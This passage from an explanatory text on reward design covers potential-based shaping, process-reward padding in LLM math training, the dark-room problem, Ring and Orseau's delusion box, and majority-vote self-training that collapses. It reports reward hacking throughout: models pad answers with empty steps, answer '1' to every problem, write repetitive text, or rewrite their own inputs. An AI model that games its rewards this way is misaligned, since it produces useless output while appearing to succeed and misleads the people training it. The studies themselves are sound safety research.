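The agent gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls. Over an episode that visits states *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on up to *s*_T, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The term γΦ(*s*₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. A sum that cancels in this way is said to telescope. All that remains is

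γ^T Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the state at the end of the episode has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(*s*₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so no policy can increase it. Every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. As Klassen points out, this holds for every policy, not just the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is also nearly optimal without it.

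Klassen's slides show the difference on a row of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of -1, and entering the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. A move right now gives 2 and a move left gives -1, so going forward and back gives 1 in total. With no discounting and no step limit, an agent can go back and forth until it has collected more reward than the goal gives. Suppose instead that the designer assigns the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. A move right still gives 2, but a move left now gives -4, so going forward and back gives -2, the same as with no bonus. This correction would also have stopped the bicycle from circling, because the penalty for moving 60 metres away from the goal on each lap would have cancelled the reward for moving 60 metres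 towards it.

With discounting, a single lap may still seem to earn a net bonus. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and the agent stands still ten steps away. At a discount factor of 0.99, its bonus is 0.99 × (−10) + 10, or 0.1 per step, so it seems to be rewarded for standing still. If it stands there forever, its discounted bonuses add up to 10. But an agent that walks to the goal also collects discounted bonuses worth 10, and receives the task reward as well.

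The guarantee depends on several conditions that practical systems often break. For example, if a step limit stops the agent in an ordinary state, the term γ^T Φ(*s*_T) remains, and the agent can gain a little by finishing in a state with high potential. Without discounting, the proof that Klassen presents also assumes that every policy eventually reaches the absorbing end state, which rules out endless loops. A step limit ensures that every episode ends, but the potential must then drop to zero at the cut-off.

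The bonus must also use the same discount factor as the return. Parr notes that people sometimes leave it out. If the bonus is Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) while the return uses a discount factor of 0.99, a step that raises the potential by 3 adds 3 to the return, and the step back subtracts only 2.97. An agent that repeats this round trip forever gets a small total reward, about 1.5, for making no progress.

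The most important condition is that the potential must not depend on the policy. The argument works because every policy that starts in *s*₀ has the same −Φ(*s*₀) term, and it fails if the agent can change the potentials. For example, if the potential measures how well the agent predicts its next observation, the agent can raise it by making its surroundings more predictable. Wang's prediction bonus had this flaw. The agents collapsed even though the bonus telescoped and could change an episode's return by at most 0.1, compared with 10 for finishing the chore.

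Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, a bonus that does not have this form may change which policy is best. In Parr's version of the condition, the bonuses around any closed path must add up to zero when there is no discounting. Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular environments. For example, a bonus for picking up a key is harmless if the agent can pick it up only once and needs it to finish.

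The theorem also doesn't determine how quickly the agent learns. According to Parr, a badly chosen potential can slow training and make the agent explore in the wrong places, although the best policy remains the best. The ideal potential of a state is the return that the best policy would earn from there. The agent is still trying to learn that return, so designers use an estimate. Klassen describes a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 and a move goes as intended 80 per cent of the time. The remaining number of steps is roughly the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential is the negative of that number.

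### Padding an answer with easy steps

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems, and argue that building on large pretrained models has not stopped systems from exploiting loopholes in their rewards. Language models that solve mathematics problems can exploit a reward in much the same way as the circling boat. The state is everything the model has written so far. This text only gets longer, so the model never returns to an earlier state and cannot loop in the strict sense. But it chooses when to stop. The end of the answer is an absorbing state that gives no further reward, so if every extra line adds reward, the model gets more by continuing.

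This happens when a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution, supplies the reward and training adds up the scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on such a sum plus a reward for a correct final answer. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. Later steps were a single word or an emoji. One step was just the word "nothing", which scored 0.13. The whole answer had a return of 146.

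In these experiments a correct answer was worth 5, so 39 steps that each read "nothing" would together score more. Each step's score was defensible, since the network had learned to recognise mistakes and an empty step contains none. The problem was that the scores were added up without a limit. Gao and colleagues also tested two common remedies, subtracting a fixed amount per step and adjusting the total for length. With either remedy, artificial answers padded with repetition could still get a higher return than the correct solution.

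They then tried two other ways of limiting the total. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a step can lower the total but never raise it. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step, and drops the score of the final step. With four steps that score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94, the rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0.96 and 0. They add up to 0.98, the score of the first step, however many steps follow. This is the same telescoping sum as in potential-based shaping. The model can still try to raise the total by writing a first step that scores well, but the total can't exceed 1. Accuracy on a standard set of competition problems, with the model always choosing its most probable next token, was as follows.

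| Reward used in training | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9 |
| Correct answer only | 30.6 |
| Correct answer and summed step scores, after the first of five rounds | 11.2 |
| Correct answer and step scores with Clip | 30.3 |
| Correct answer and step scores with Delta | 30.7 |
| Correct answer and step scores with both | 31.4 |

Training on the sum of the step scores cut the model's accuracy by more than half. Limiting the total stopped the model from exploiting the scores and removed the harm, but even the best version beat the plain reward for correct answers by less than one point.

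Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum of the step scores with the minimum, so that a solution scores only as high as its worst step. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the sum is 2.0 and the minimum is 0.3. Ten more steps at 0.9 raise the sum to 11.0 and leave the minimum at 0.3. When they trained on sums, the run collapsed almost at once. Opening remarks about how to approach the problem scored higher than attempts to solve it, which might contain errors, and the model learned to write only the remarks. With the minimum, training on step scores alone reached about the same performance as training on correct answers, in roughly 30 per cent of the updates.

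Using a minimum favours short answers, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it, much as a penalty per step favours ending an episode early. The hacks that Cheng and colleagues observed included answers with a single step and answers with none. The minimum may not be the only cause, since they countered the single-step answers by changing the average against which training compares each answer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites further studies in which trained models either inserted many correct but needless steps or wrote extremely few, without becoming more accurate.

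Cheng and colleagues got their best results by scoring the steps and also checking the final answer for a tenth of the problems. The model averaged 53.3 per cent across five mathematics benchmarks. But some long and highly repetitive answers still passed the check, and training collapsed within five updates of starting to reward them.

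## The dark room argument: would an agent that avoids surprise do nothing?

The circling boat and the padded answers exploited rewards for particular events, such as hitting a target or writing an acceptable line. An agent can exploit a reward for correct prediction without any such event, because its predictions are most accurate where nothing happens. Neuroscientists and philosophers found this problem in theories of the brain long before anyone rewarded a language model for its predictions.

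### The argument, and how to measure surprise

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and works to reduce its errors. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends the idea to action: a creature also moves so as to make its sensations less surprising. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss an objection that critics keep raising:

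1. An agent acts so as to minimise surprise.
2. An empty, dark, unchanging room minimises surprise.
3. The agent will therefore find such a room and stay there.

People and most animals do not stay in dark rooms. A defender of the theory that they act to avoid surprise has to either show that the room is not the least surprising place for them or concede that they want something besides low surprise.

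Surprise here means improbability, which need not go with any feeling. If an agent's model *m* gives an observation *o* the probability p(*o* | *m*), the surprise is −log p(*o* | *m*). With natural logarithms:

- an observation with probability 0.99 has a surprise of 0.01
- an observation with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61

Better learning cannot always remove surprise. On a street where a hundred scenes are equally likely, an agent with a perfect model still has a surprise of 4.61 nats at every glance. In a room where it expects darkness with probability 0.99, its surprise at seeing darkness is 0.01 nats. The agent has to change what it observes to reduce its surprise from 4.61 to 0.01.

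An agent usually can't calculate its surprise exactly, but it can calculate its free energy, which is never smaller than its surprise, as *Scaling active inference* (2019) explains. Lowering its free energy therefore lowers an upper limit on its surprise.

### Surprise depends on what the agent expects

Friston and colleagues wrote their paper as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston rejects the premise that a dark room minimises surprise. The signals in the room hardly vary, so their entropy, H(*s*), is low. But surprise also depends on the model making the predictions, and Friston writes the average surprise under a model as H(*s* | *m*). Evolution and experience have prepared most animals for food, light and movement, so their models assign a low probability to a long stay in the dark. Friston compares the room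 to a football ground that is empty on match day, which surprises a visitor even though the scene is simple. Some animals do live in caves, and their models predict darkness.

To illustrate the reply, suppose an agent's model gives each of a hundred street scenes a weight of 10 and darkness a weight of 1, and each observation's probability is its weight divided by the total, 1,001. Surprise, the negative natural log of that probability, is then 4.61 for a street scene and 6.91 for darkness. The agent should therefore leave the dark room, even though nothing in the room ever changes.

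If the agent learns by adding 1 to the weight of whatever it observes, ten moments in the dark raise the weight of darkness to 11. Each street scene still has a weight of 10, so staying is now less surprising than leaving. An agent that minimised only immediate surprise would have left at once, but one that planned ahead would stay through the ten surprising moments to reach the less surprising ones that follow. Friston's reply therefore works only if time in the dark does not erase the agent's expectations.

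Thornton also objects that if the theory allows an agent any expectations at all, it fits any behaviour and is true by definition. If it allows none, so that surprise reflects only how often each sensation occurs, it predicts that the agent will stay in a dark room. Thornton imagines camera robots at a football stadium, all of which minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, a robot that expects images made of blobs does nothing, while one that understands football recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees.

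Clark answers that robots that had to survive could not assign probabilities as they liked. Friston adds that in any given environment one model has the lowest average free energy, and selection would favour that model. Clark still doubts that the principle alone explains how creatures came to have their particular expectations, and Thornton remains unconvinced.

### Expectations that work like desires

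Sun and Firestone argue in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that hunger would not drive a surprise-avoiding agent out of the room, because an agent that stays gets steadily hungrier, which is easy to predict. They accept that the agent would leave if it made a prediction about itself, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms". But they suspect that people don't make such predictions, and they object that, if people do, such predictions could explain any behaviour. People would dance, for example, because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's account of habits that nobody rewards, such as talking to oneself. Skinner called these habits self-reinforcing, and Noam Chomsky replied that the word, used this way, explained nothing.

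They also ask why a thirsty agent should drink. According to the theory, the agent predicts that it is drinking and finds that it is not. It can remove the error by fetching water or by dropping the prediction, and the second is often easier. If no evidence could change the prediction, the agent could not drop it, but people who fast or go on hunger strike do seem to change what they expect of themselves.

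Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that creatures need optimistic predictions. The body keeps expecting adequate blood sugar even in a famine. Each prediction has a precision, a level of confidence that helps determine whether a mismatch changes the prediction or leads the body to act. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, but in a hunger striker a social or political expectation temporarily has higher precision. They argue that once a researcher specifies a creature's body and habitat, the theory can be used to make testable claims about how the creature will act.

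Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), respond by adding a nutrient drip and a thermostat to the room, so that every prediction about the body comes true. They doubt that anyone would stay. Optimistic predictions might also include seeing friends and going on hikes, but then what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. For an ascetic, the optimistic prediction is a day of solitary meditation. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem, because people who expect to drink too much on a night out may take less cash with them, whereas they would drink more if predictions fulfilled themselves.

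The mathematics supports the objection that this reply brings desires back as a second objective, also called "surprise". *Scaling active inference* describes how these models encode an agent's goals as prior preferences, which give favourable observations a high probability. Suppose an agent gives being fed a probability of 0.9 and being hungry 0.1, and never revises these numbers. Being fed then has the lower surprise, by 2.2. A reinforcement learner that received 2.2 more reward for being fed than for being hungry would have the same incentive. With a finite set of outcomes, a designer can rewrite any reward as a fixed expectation in this way.

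*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* draws a similar distinction. An agent without preferences has the lowest free energy when its model fits the world accurately, but if the agent has preferences, the minimum also depends on them. Animals may encode their goals as expectations, in which case the dark room argument doesn't refute the theory, but the builder of a machine can't rely on evolution to have encoded the machine's goals this way.

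Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, studied the problem with a simulated agent and propose that the paradox arises mainly from a long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. An accurate model of a dark room predicts darkness and gives the agent no reason to leave. A model biased towards other conditions produces errors there, which the agent can reduce by moving. This reply also denies that the room minimises surprise, but it relies on a bias that functions as a goal.

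### Leaving the room to learn

Wanting to leave a dark room is different from wanting to explore, as *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* points out. Fixed expectations deal with leaving. For exploration, Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), appeal to the long run: an agent that wants little surprise in the future should accept some now in order to learn. In their account it minimises expected free energy, which *Scaling active inference* divides into two parts:

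expected free energy = −(expected match with preferences) − (expected information gain)

Information gain measures how far an observation would change the agent's beliefs. Suppose a door is equally likely to lead to a kitchen or to a cupboard. Looking once removes the uncertainty, for a gain of log 2, or 0.69. If opening the door makes the preference term 0.5 worse, the agent opens it, because the gain is larger. Once it knows what is behind the door, looking again gains nothing and still makes the preference term 0.5 worse. In a small world that never changes, the agent eventually has nothing left to learn, and where it settles depends only on its preferences.

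Seth and colleagues argue that the information term follows from the mathematics and wasn't added separately. If so, the agent still has only one aim, to reduce surprise, and staying in the room fails to achieve it over a long period. That failure is doubtful if the agent can stay in the room for ever, because knowing what the street is like reduces its future surprise only if it will have to go there. An animal will have to go out for food, but an agent without needs has no reason to prepare for the street unless it values information for its own sake, which is a second objective.

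Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues never say how long the long run is, which could be a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. They also point to people who replay a favourite song, which teaches them little, and to terminally ill patients who take a last trip. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework whose value lies in the testable hypotheses it generates, not in any attempt to prove or falsify the principle itself.

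Definitions of intelligence as the ability to predict have the same gap. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, finds that they do not adequately explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefits, and adds the ability to benefit from predictions as a separate component.

### An agent that controls its own inputs

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), consider an artificial agent with none of an animal's needs. It gets a utility of 1 whenever it predicts its next input correctly and 0 otherwise, and it tries to maximise the total over a fixed number of future steps. They give it a "delusion box", a program between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can rewrite at every step. They argue that this agent will use the box to replace what it senses of the world with a predictable sequence.

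The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent is a variation on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and could not run on any real computer. It has already explored enough to give the box's existence as high a probability as the argument needs. The world outside the box cannot read the box's program, and at this stage nothing can damage the agent. Ring and Orseau call the result a "statement" supported by an "argument", not a theorem.

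The argument is based on how many mistakes an agent makes. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the environments still under consideration, measured by probability. An agent that first gave the true environment a probability of 1/1,024 therefore makes about ten mistakes before identifying it. If the agent gave all environments that contain a delusion box a combined probability of 1/8, it makes about three mistakes before it is convinced that it has a box. It then switches to a trivial input and avoids the other seven mistakes.

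The agent can therefore avoid the real world even if that world isn't random. After ten mistakes, this agent would have predicted the real world perfectly too. The trivial input is better only because it requires less learning. Similarly, a short trick becomes more common in training while the model is still bad at the task.

Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others. A reward-seeking agent also uses the box, to set its reward to the maximum, but it can leave the rest of its input unchanged and continue to observe the world. An agent with a fixed goal, which it judges by its observations alone, uses the box to produce the observations that count as success, so it too stops observing the world. A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, will not keep using the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau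 then let the environment alter the agent's code. This gives the prediction-seeking agent a reason to observe the world, because it needs information to protect itself, but gathering that information leads to prediction errors.

### Programs that avoid or seek surprise

Real programs that avoid surprise do not always sit still. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents with the reward

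*r* = log p(*s*)

where p(*s*) is the probability of the current state, estimated from the states already seen in the episode. A state with probability 0.5 earns −0.69 and one with probability 0.01 earns −4.61, so familiar states pay better. In Tetris, new pieces keep arriving, and the board of an unskilled player fills up in ever different ways. A player who clears rows keeps the board low and familiar. With no other reward, the agent learned to play almost perfectly, on a par with an agent trained on the game's real objective. In the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents that sought novelty jumped off, since falling produced more varied states.

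Surprise-avoiding agents can also accept surprise now to reduce it later. In one environment, enemies pursue the agent, and the doors to a safe room change position in every episode. Looking for the doors raises surprise at first and lowers it afterwards. The agent didn't explore enough to reach the room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for novelty. The safe room is a kind of dark room, and going there is the right behaviour in that game.

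They chose these environments because each is unstable, meaning that disruptions occur whatever the agent does. They warn that in static environments their method may find a trivial way to keep surprise low. To tell unstable environments from static ones, they compared the entropy of the states that different agents visited. In Tetris, the surprise-avoiding agent's entropy was 11.9 below that of a random agent, and a novelty-seeking agent's was 1.5 above it. In the Atari game Berzerk, the surprise-avoiding agent's was 2.9 below and the novelty-seeking agent's was 17.2 above. An agent in Berzerk has little disorder to remove and plenty of novelty to find, and they expected their method to do badly on most Atari games. Even in Tetris, a pause button like the one Murphy's program pressed would have let the agent keep the board familiar without learning to play.

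*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) shows that an agent that minimises surprise can either act or do nothing, depending on its environment. On a map full of randomly moving butterflies, the agent learned to catch them, because each catch left less movement to surprise it. In a maze where nothing moved, the same kind of agent stood still. An agent that maximised surprise found its way through the maze but avoided the butterflies.

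Their own agent decides at the start of each episode whether to seek surprise or avoid it. It gradually favours whichever choice produces an entropy furthest from a random agent's, whether higher or lower. In the maze, only this agent and the surprise-maximising one consistently reached the goal. This works because the rule rewards the agent for affecting its surroundings, and an agent that stands still in a static maze hardly affects them.

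An explicit term for information gain does not guarantee exploration either. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) used neural networks to build, in stages, an agent of the kind that Seth and colleagues describe. At the stage before the complete agent, a model that minimised expected free energy kept choosing the action "down". It learned to predict the results of "down" very well but gathered too little data to predict the results of any other action. The information term should have led it to try the actions it had neglected. Champion and colleagues tried five definitions of expected free energy and three ways of selecting actions, and conclude that the right formula for the information term is still an open question. Whether the theoretical reply to the dark room argument works in practice therefore depends on the formula used.

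Curiosity can also trap an agent. Suppose an agent earns more reward the worse its predictions are, and it finds a television that shows one of a thousand pictures at random. Each picture has a surprise of 6.91, however long the agent watches. A new corridor is surprising only until the agent has learned its layout, so watching the television eventually earns more reward than exploring. Hugessen and colleagues call this the "noisy-TV problem". Wang, citing 2019 work by Burda and colleagues, describes the noisy television and the dark room as the same failure, reached by seeking surprise in one case and avoiding it in the other.

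An agent rewarded for information gain avoids the television if its model can recognise noise, because one more random picture then doesn't change its beliefs. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent resists the delusion box but would sit in front of the television, because it considers only deterministic environments. Every unpredictable picture rules out some of those environments, which counts as gaining knowledge.

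### What a language model would need to stay out

These replies and experiments suggest that a surprise-avoiding agent can stay active for several reasons. It may have expectations that a dark room violates and that learning cannot erase. It may value information. Or its environment may keep disturbing it, and it may have no way to make its own inputs trivially predictable.

A reward for predicting the next observation correctly gives a language model none of these. It depends only on whether the prediction matches the observation, so correctly predicting that a drawer is still open earns as much as predicting that a mug is now clean. The model has plenty of expectations about kitchens from its initial training, and it may well assign a low probability to a cook opening the same drawer fifty times. But the reward depends on the predictions the model writes during the task, and training can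 change those. The KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, is weak at the usual settings.

The reward also gives no credit for gaining information, so for a model rewarded only for correct predictions, entering an unfamiliar room mainly adds a risk of error. A household game such as ALFWorld changes only when the agent gives a command, and nothing like hunger interrupts the agent before the step limit. The agent doesn't need a delusion box, because it chooses both the action and the prediction, and can pick an action whose result it already knows.

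A reward for finishing the task can give an agent a reason to leave its dark room, since it never earns that reward by staying. Wang's agents had such a reward and collapsed anyway, which the dark room argument alone cannot explain. Their bonus depended on the change in accuracy from one step to the next, so an agent that was already always right earned no further bonus by staying where it was.

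## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Unlike Wang's household agents, a model rewarded for agreeing with itself can keep collecting the full reward forever by giving the same answer to every question. Developers use such rewards because correct answers are expensive to produce, especially for problems that few experts can solve.

### Counting votes

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, set out the usual procedure, which needs only a list of problems:

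1. The model writes several solutions to a problem.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and counts how often each answer occurs.
3. The commonest answer stands in for the correct one.
4. Every solution with that answer earns 1, and every other solution earns 0.
5. A policy gradient update makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

Suppose eight solutions end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 7. The five that end in 12 get a reward of 1. Group normalisation then gives those five an advantage of +0.72 and the other three an advantage of −1.21. If the correct answer is 15, the update makes both correct solutions less likely.

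Suppose the model chooses between two answers, gives the likelier one with probability *p*, and writes three solutions. If all three agree, the average reward is 1. If they split two to one, it is 2/3. The expected reward is therefore 1 − *p*(1 − *p*).

| Probability of the likelier answer | Expected reward | Accuracy if that answer is right | Accuracy if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50% | 50% |
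| 0.7 | 0.79 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

The reward rises as the model's answers agree more, whether or not the answer they agree on is right. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) calculates that with three samples, the average push towards the likelier answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the probability of that answer. This is positive whenever *p* is between a half and 1, so on average training strengthens whichever answer is already more likely.

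A model that reliably solves every problem gets a reward of 1 for each answer, and so does a model that answers "0" to everything. Shafayat and colleagues therefore expect training to find the constant answer when that is easier than learning to solve the problems. Once every sample agrees, the reward produces no more updates, and only the weak KL penalty still affects the model.

### Rewarding confidence

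Other self-agreement rewards use the probabilities that the model gives to its own tokens instead of a vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared four of these rewards with majority voting. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 competition problems and tuned the settings for each reward separately.

| Reward | What it measures | What happened in training |
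|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the commonest answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | How far the probabilities for each next token are from being equal | Slow decline |
| Probability | The product of the probabilities of all tokens written | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | The average log probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy of the choice of each token | Repetitive text |

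The short answers and the repetition both follow from the formulas. If a model gives each token it writes a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for a ten-token answer and 0.00003 for a hundred-token answer, so using the product as the reward favours short answers. Averaging the log probabilities removes that incentive but rewards repetition. A hundred tokens at 0.9 have an average log probability of −0.105. If the model then adds 300 tokens of repetition, each with a probability of 0.99, the average rises to −0.034.

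### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by majority vote. Each update used 16 problems, with 32 solutions per problem. They compared three training sets: 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, 919 older problems from the AIME competition, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems. They measured accuracy on recent competition problems that the model had not trained on.

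At its best, voting roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy with all three training sets. On MATH and AIME it matched training on correct answers. On DAPO it reached about 75 per cent of the final performance from training on correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell steeply. As accuracy collapsed, the model's self-assigned reward and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also led to collapse.

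After 1,200 updates on DAPO, the model answered "1" to every problem. One complete response consisted of the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. The surrounding tokens were close to random because the vote counts only the final answer. A developer monitoring only token entropy would have seen plenty of variety, even though the answer was always the same.

In He and colleagues' experiments, changing the settings affected when collapse happened but rarely prevented it. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of solutions, then combined the most stable choices. Majority voting still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

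The number of training problems mattered much more. With 600 updates in every run, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. The runs with 32 problems reached almost complete agreement without losing accuracy on other problems.

How soon training collapses also depends on the starting model. He et al. trained seven models by majority vote and counted the updates until fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards matched those that the correct answers would have given. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, this took between 14 and 195 updates. The models that took longest to collapse also tended to gain most from training on correct answers.

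They attribute the timing to how well a model's confidence tracks correctness, which accuracy alone does not measure. Suppose one model gets each problem right in 40 per cent of its attempts and spreads the rest across many different wrong answers. The vote is then nearly always right. Another model always solves 40 per cent of the problems and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. Its accuracy is also 40 per cent, but the vote is wrong on 60 per cent of the problems.

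Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found the benefits narrower still. Only models specialised in mathematics improved under majority voting, while a general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained briefly on science questions before collapsing after 500 updates. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. An earlier comparison by He and colleagues had found self-certainty to be one of the two slowest rewards to decline, but it covered only one pass through the data.

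### The case for these rewards

The usual defence of self-agreement rewards is that they sharpen what a model already knows. Voting is more accurate than a single answer as long as errors are scattered, and training on the vote teaches the model to give the winning answer on its first try. He et al. prove a version of this for a single problem. If the same answer keeps winning and each update makes it more likely, the model converges on the answer that was most common at the start.

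Sharpening can raise accuracy a good deal without teaching the model to solve anything new. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time on each of 60 problems. On each of another 40, it is right 20 per cent of the time and usually gives one particular wrong answer. Its overall accuracy is 44 per cent. Complete sharpening raises this to 60 per cent, because the model now always solves the first 60 problems, but it no longer solves any of the other 40.

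*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems under majority voting and found losses that average accuracy can hide. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models already solved 44.5 per cent of the problems reliably. They could solve another 21.6 per cent at first but got worse at them, and only 0.7 per cent went from unsolved to solved. A small Llama model got worse at more than half of the problems in one benchmark while its average accuracy held steady or rose slightly. Models rarely recovered on the problems they had got worse at.

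Yet a model rewarded for wrong majority answers on some problems can still improve on others. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its most common answer was nearly always wrong. The model settled on the wrong answers but still improved on two benchmarks. Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately cannot explain this improvement, because training on one set of problems improved its answers to others.

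*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. All problems in a batch change the same parameters, and a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the measured change in the model's response to it. Wrong votes push the parameters in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while correct votes share a direction and add up. In five models, after correction for sampling noise, the average update from voting pointed the same way as the update from correct answers.

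They also deliberately corrupted the correct labels. When they reversed 20 per cent of the rewards at random, the resulting update pointed in nearly the same direction as the correct one, with a cosine of about 1. When they reversed the same share according to response length, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they reversed 30 per cent this way, it was slightly negative, so training would have moved the model away from the correct answers. The number of errors therefore matters less than whether they follow a pattern.

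This explains the early gains well, but the training runs behind it lasted only about 20 updates, and Shafayat and colleagues' model did not peak until 400 or later. Even over 20 updates, training on correct answers raised the share of benchmark problems on which the most common answer was right from 74.7 to 84.5 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent for voting.

### How every problem comes to share one answer

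Sharpening would leave each problem with its own answer, right or wrong, so it does not explain why a model answers "1" to all of them, or why this happens with 512 problems and not with 128. Ding's explanation is that problems also share parameters, such as a general preference for a particular number.

In Ding's simplified model, each of *N* problems has two possible answers and its own parameter, and one shared parameter shifts all the answers together. Each problem's own parameter receives 1/*N* of the training signal, while the shared one receives some from every problem. Suppose the shared parameter leans slightly towards one answer by chance. With three samples per problem, this lean grows while the likelier answer to a typical problem has a probability below about 0.79, and shrinks above that. With more problems, each one takes longer to reach this threshold, so the lean has longer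 to grow. If it becomes large enough, it changes which answer is likelier on the problems that initially favoured the other one.

Simulations showed a sharp threshold, at about 540 problems in one setting. Well above it, the reward rose to almost 1 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Ding then trained a small neural network to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. The network never collapsed when its design ruled out any shift common to all answers, and adding such a shift back brought the collapse back.

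Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and the theory underestimates the risk of collapse even in the small network. In one setting it predicted almost no growth in the shared lean, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. The theory fits the effect of dataset size that He and colleagues measured. It is also compatible with Wilson and colleagues' result, because a constant answer is an error shared by every problem and so does not cancel out.

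### Repairs that keep the vote

Stopping training early preserves most of the gain. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of DAPO with correct answers and tracked when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same point, so a small labelled sample was enough. However, stopping early does not let the model improve further, and a developer with no correct answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks.

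The votes can be frozen by having the starting model vote once on every problem and keeping those labels throughout training. A model that answers "1" to everything then earns a reward only where the label is 1. Shafayat and colleagues found that frozen labels made training much more stable, with performance comparable to live voting. But Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model, though nearly as accurate as live votes, delivered far less of the update that correct answers would have given. The added stability may therefore come with some loss of learning.

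Training on easier problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the starting model agreed with itself most often, which they could select without correct answers. The model did not collapse in three passes, and it performed about as well as one trained on correct answers to the whole set. Choosing the easiest third by the starting model's accuracy, which does require correct answers, also prevented collapse. In that run the reward quickly levelled off near 0.9, which left little to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues warn that longer training on the easy problems might still end in collapse.

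Training several models together can reduce how much each one reinforces its own mistakes. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two or more separate models at once and rewards each for matching another's majority answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.0 to 7.9 per cent over the starting models on seven benchmarks, and training stayed stable where ordinary voting collapsed. Models from different families worked better than closely related ones, which soon agreed on most answers. Two models can still earn the full reward by answering "0" to every question. Using different models makes that outcome harder to reach, though longer runs would be needed to show how much harder.

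Rewards that value variety have had mixed results. Lin and colleagues give a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes, as long as the winner keeps changing. They also reduce the reward while the vote is unstable, and often skip problems whose once-disputed answer has settled. The average accuracy of the three models was:

| Model | Before training (per cent) | Majority vote (per cent) | With all three changes (per cent) |
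|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
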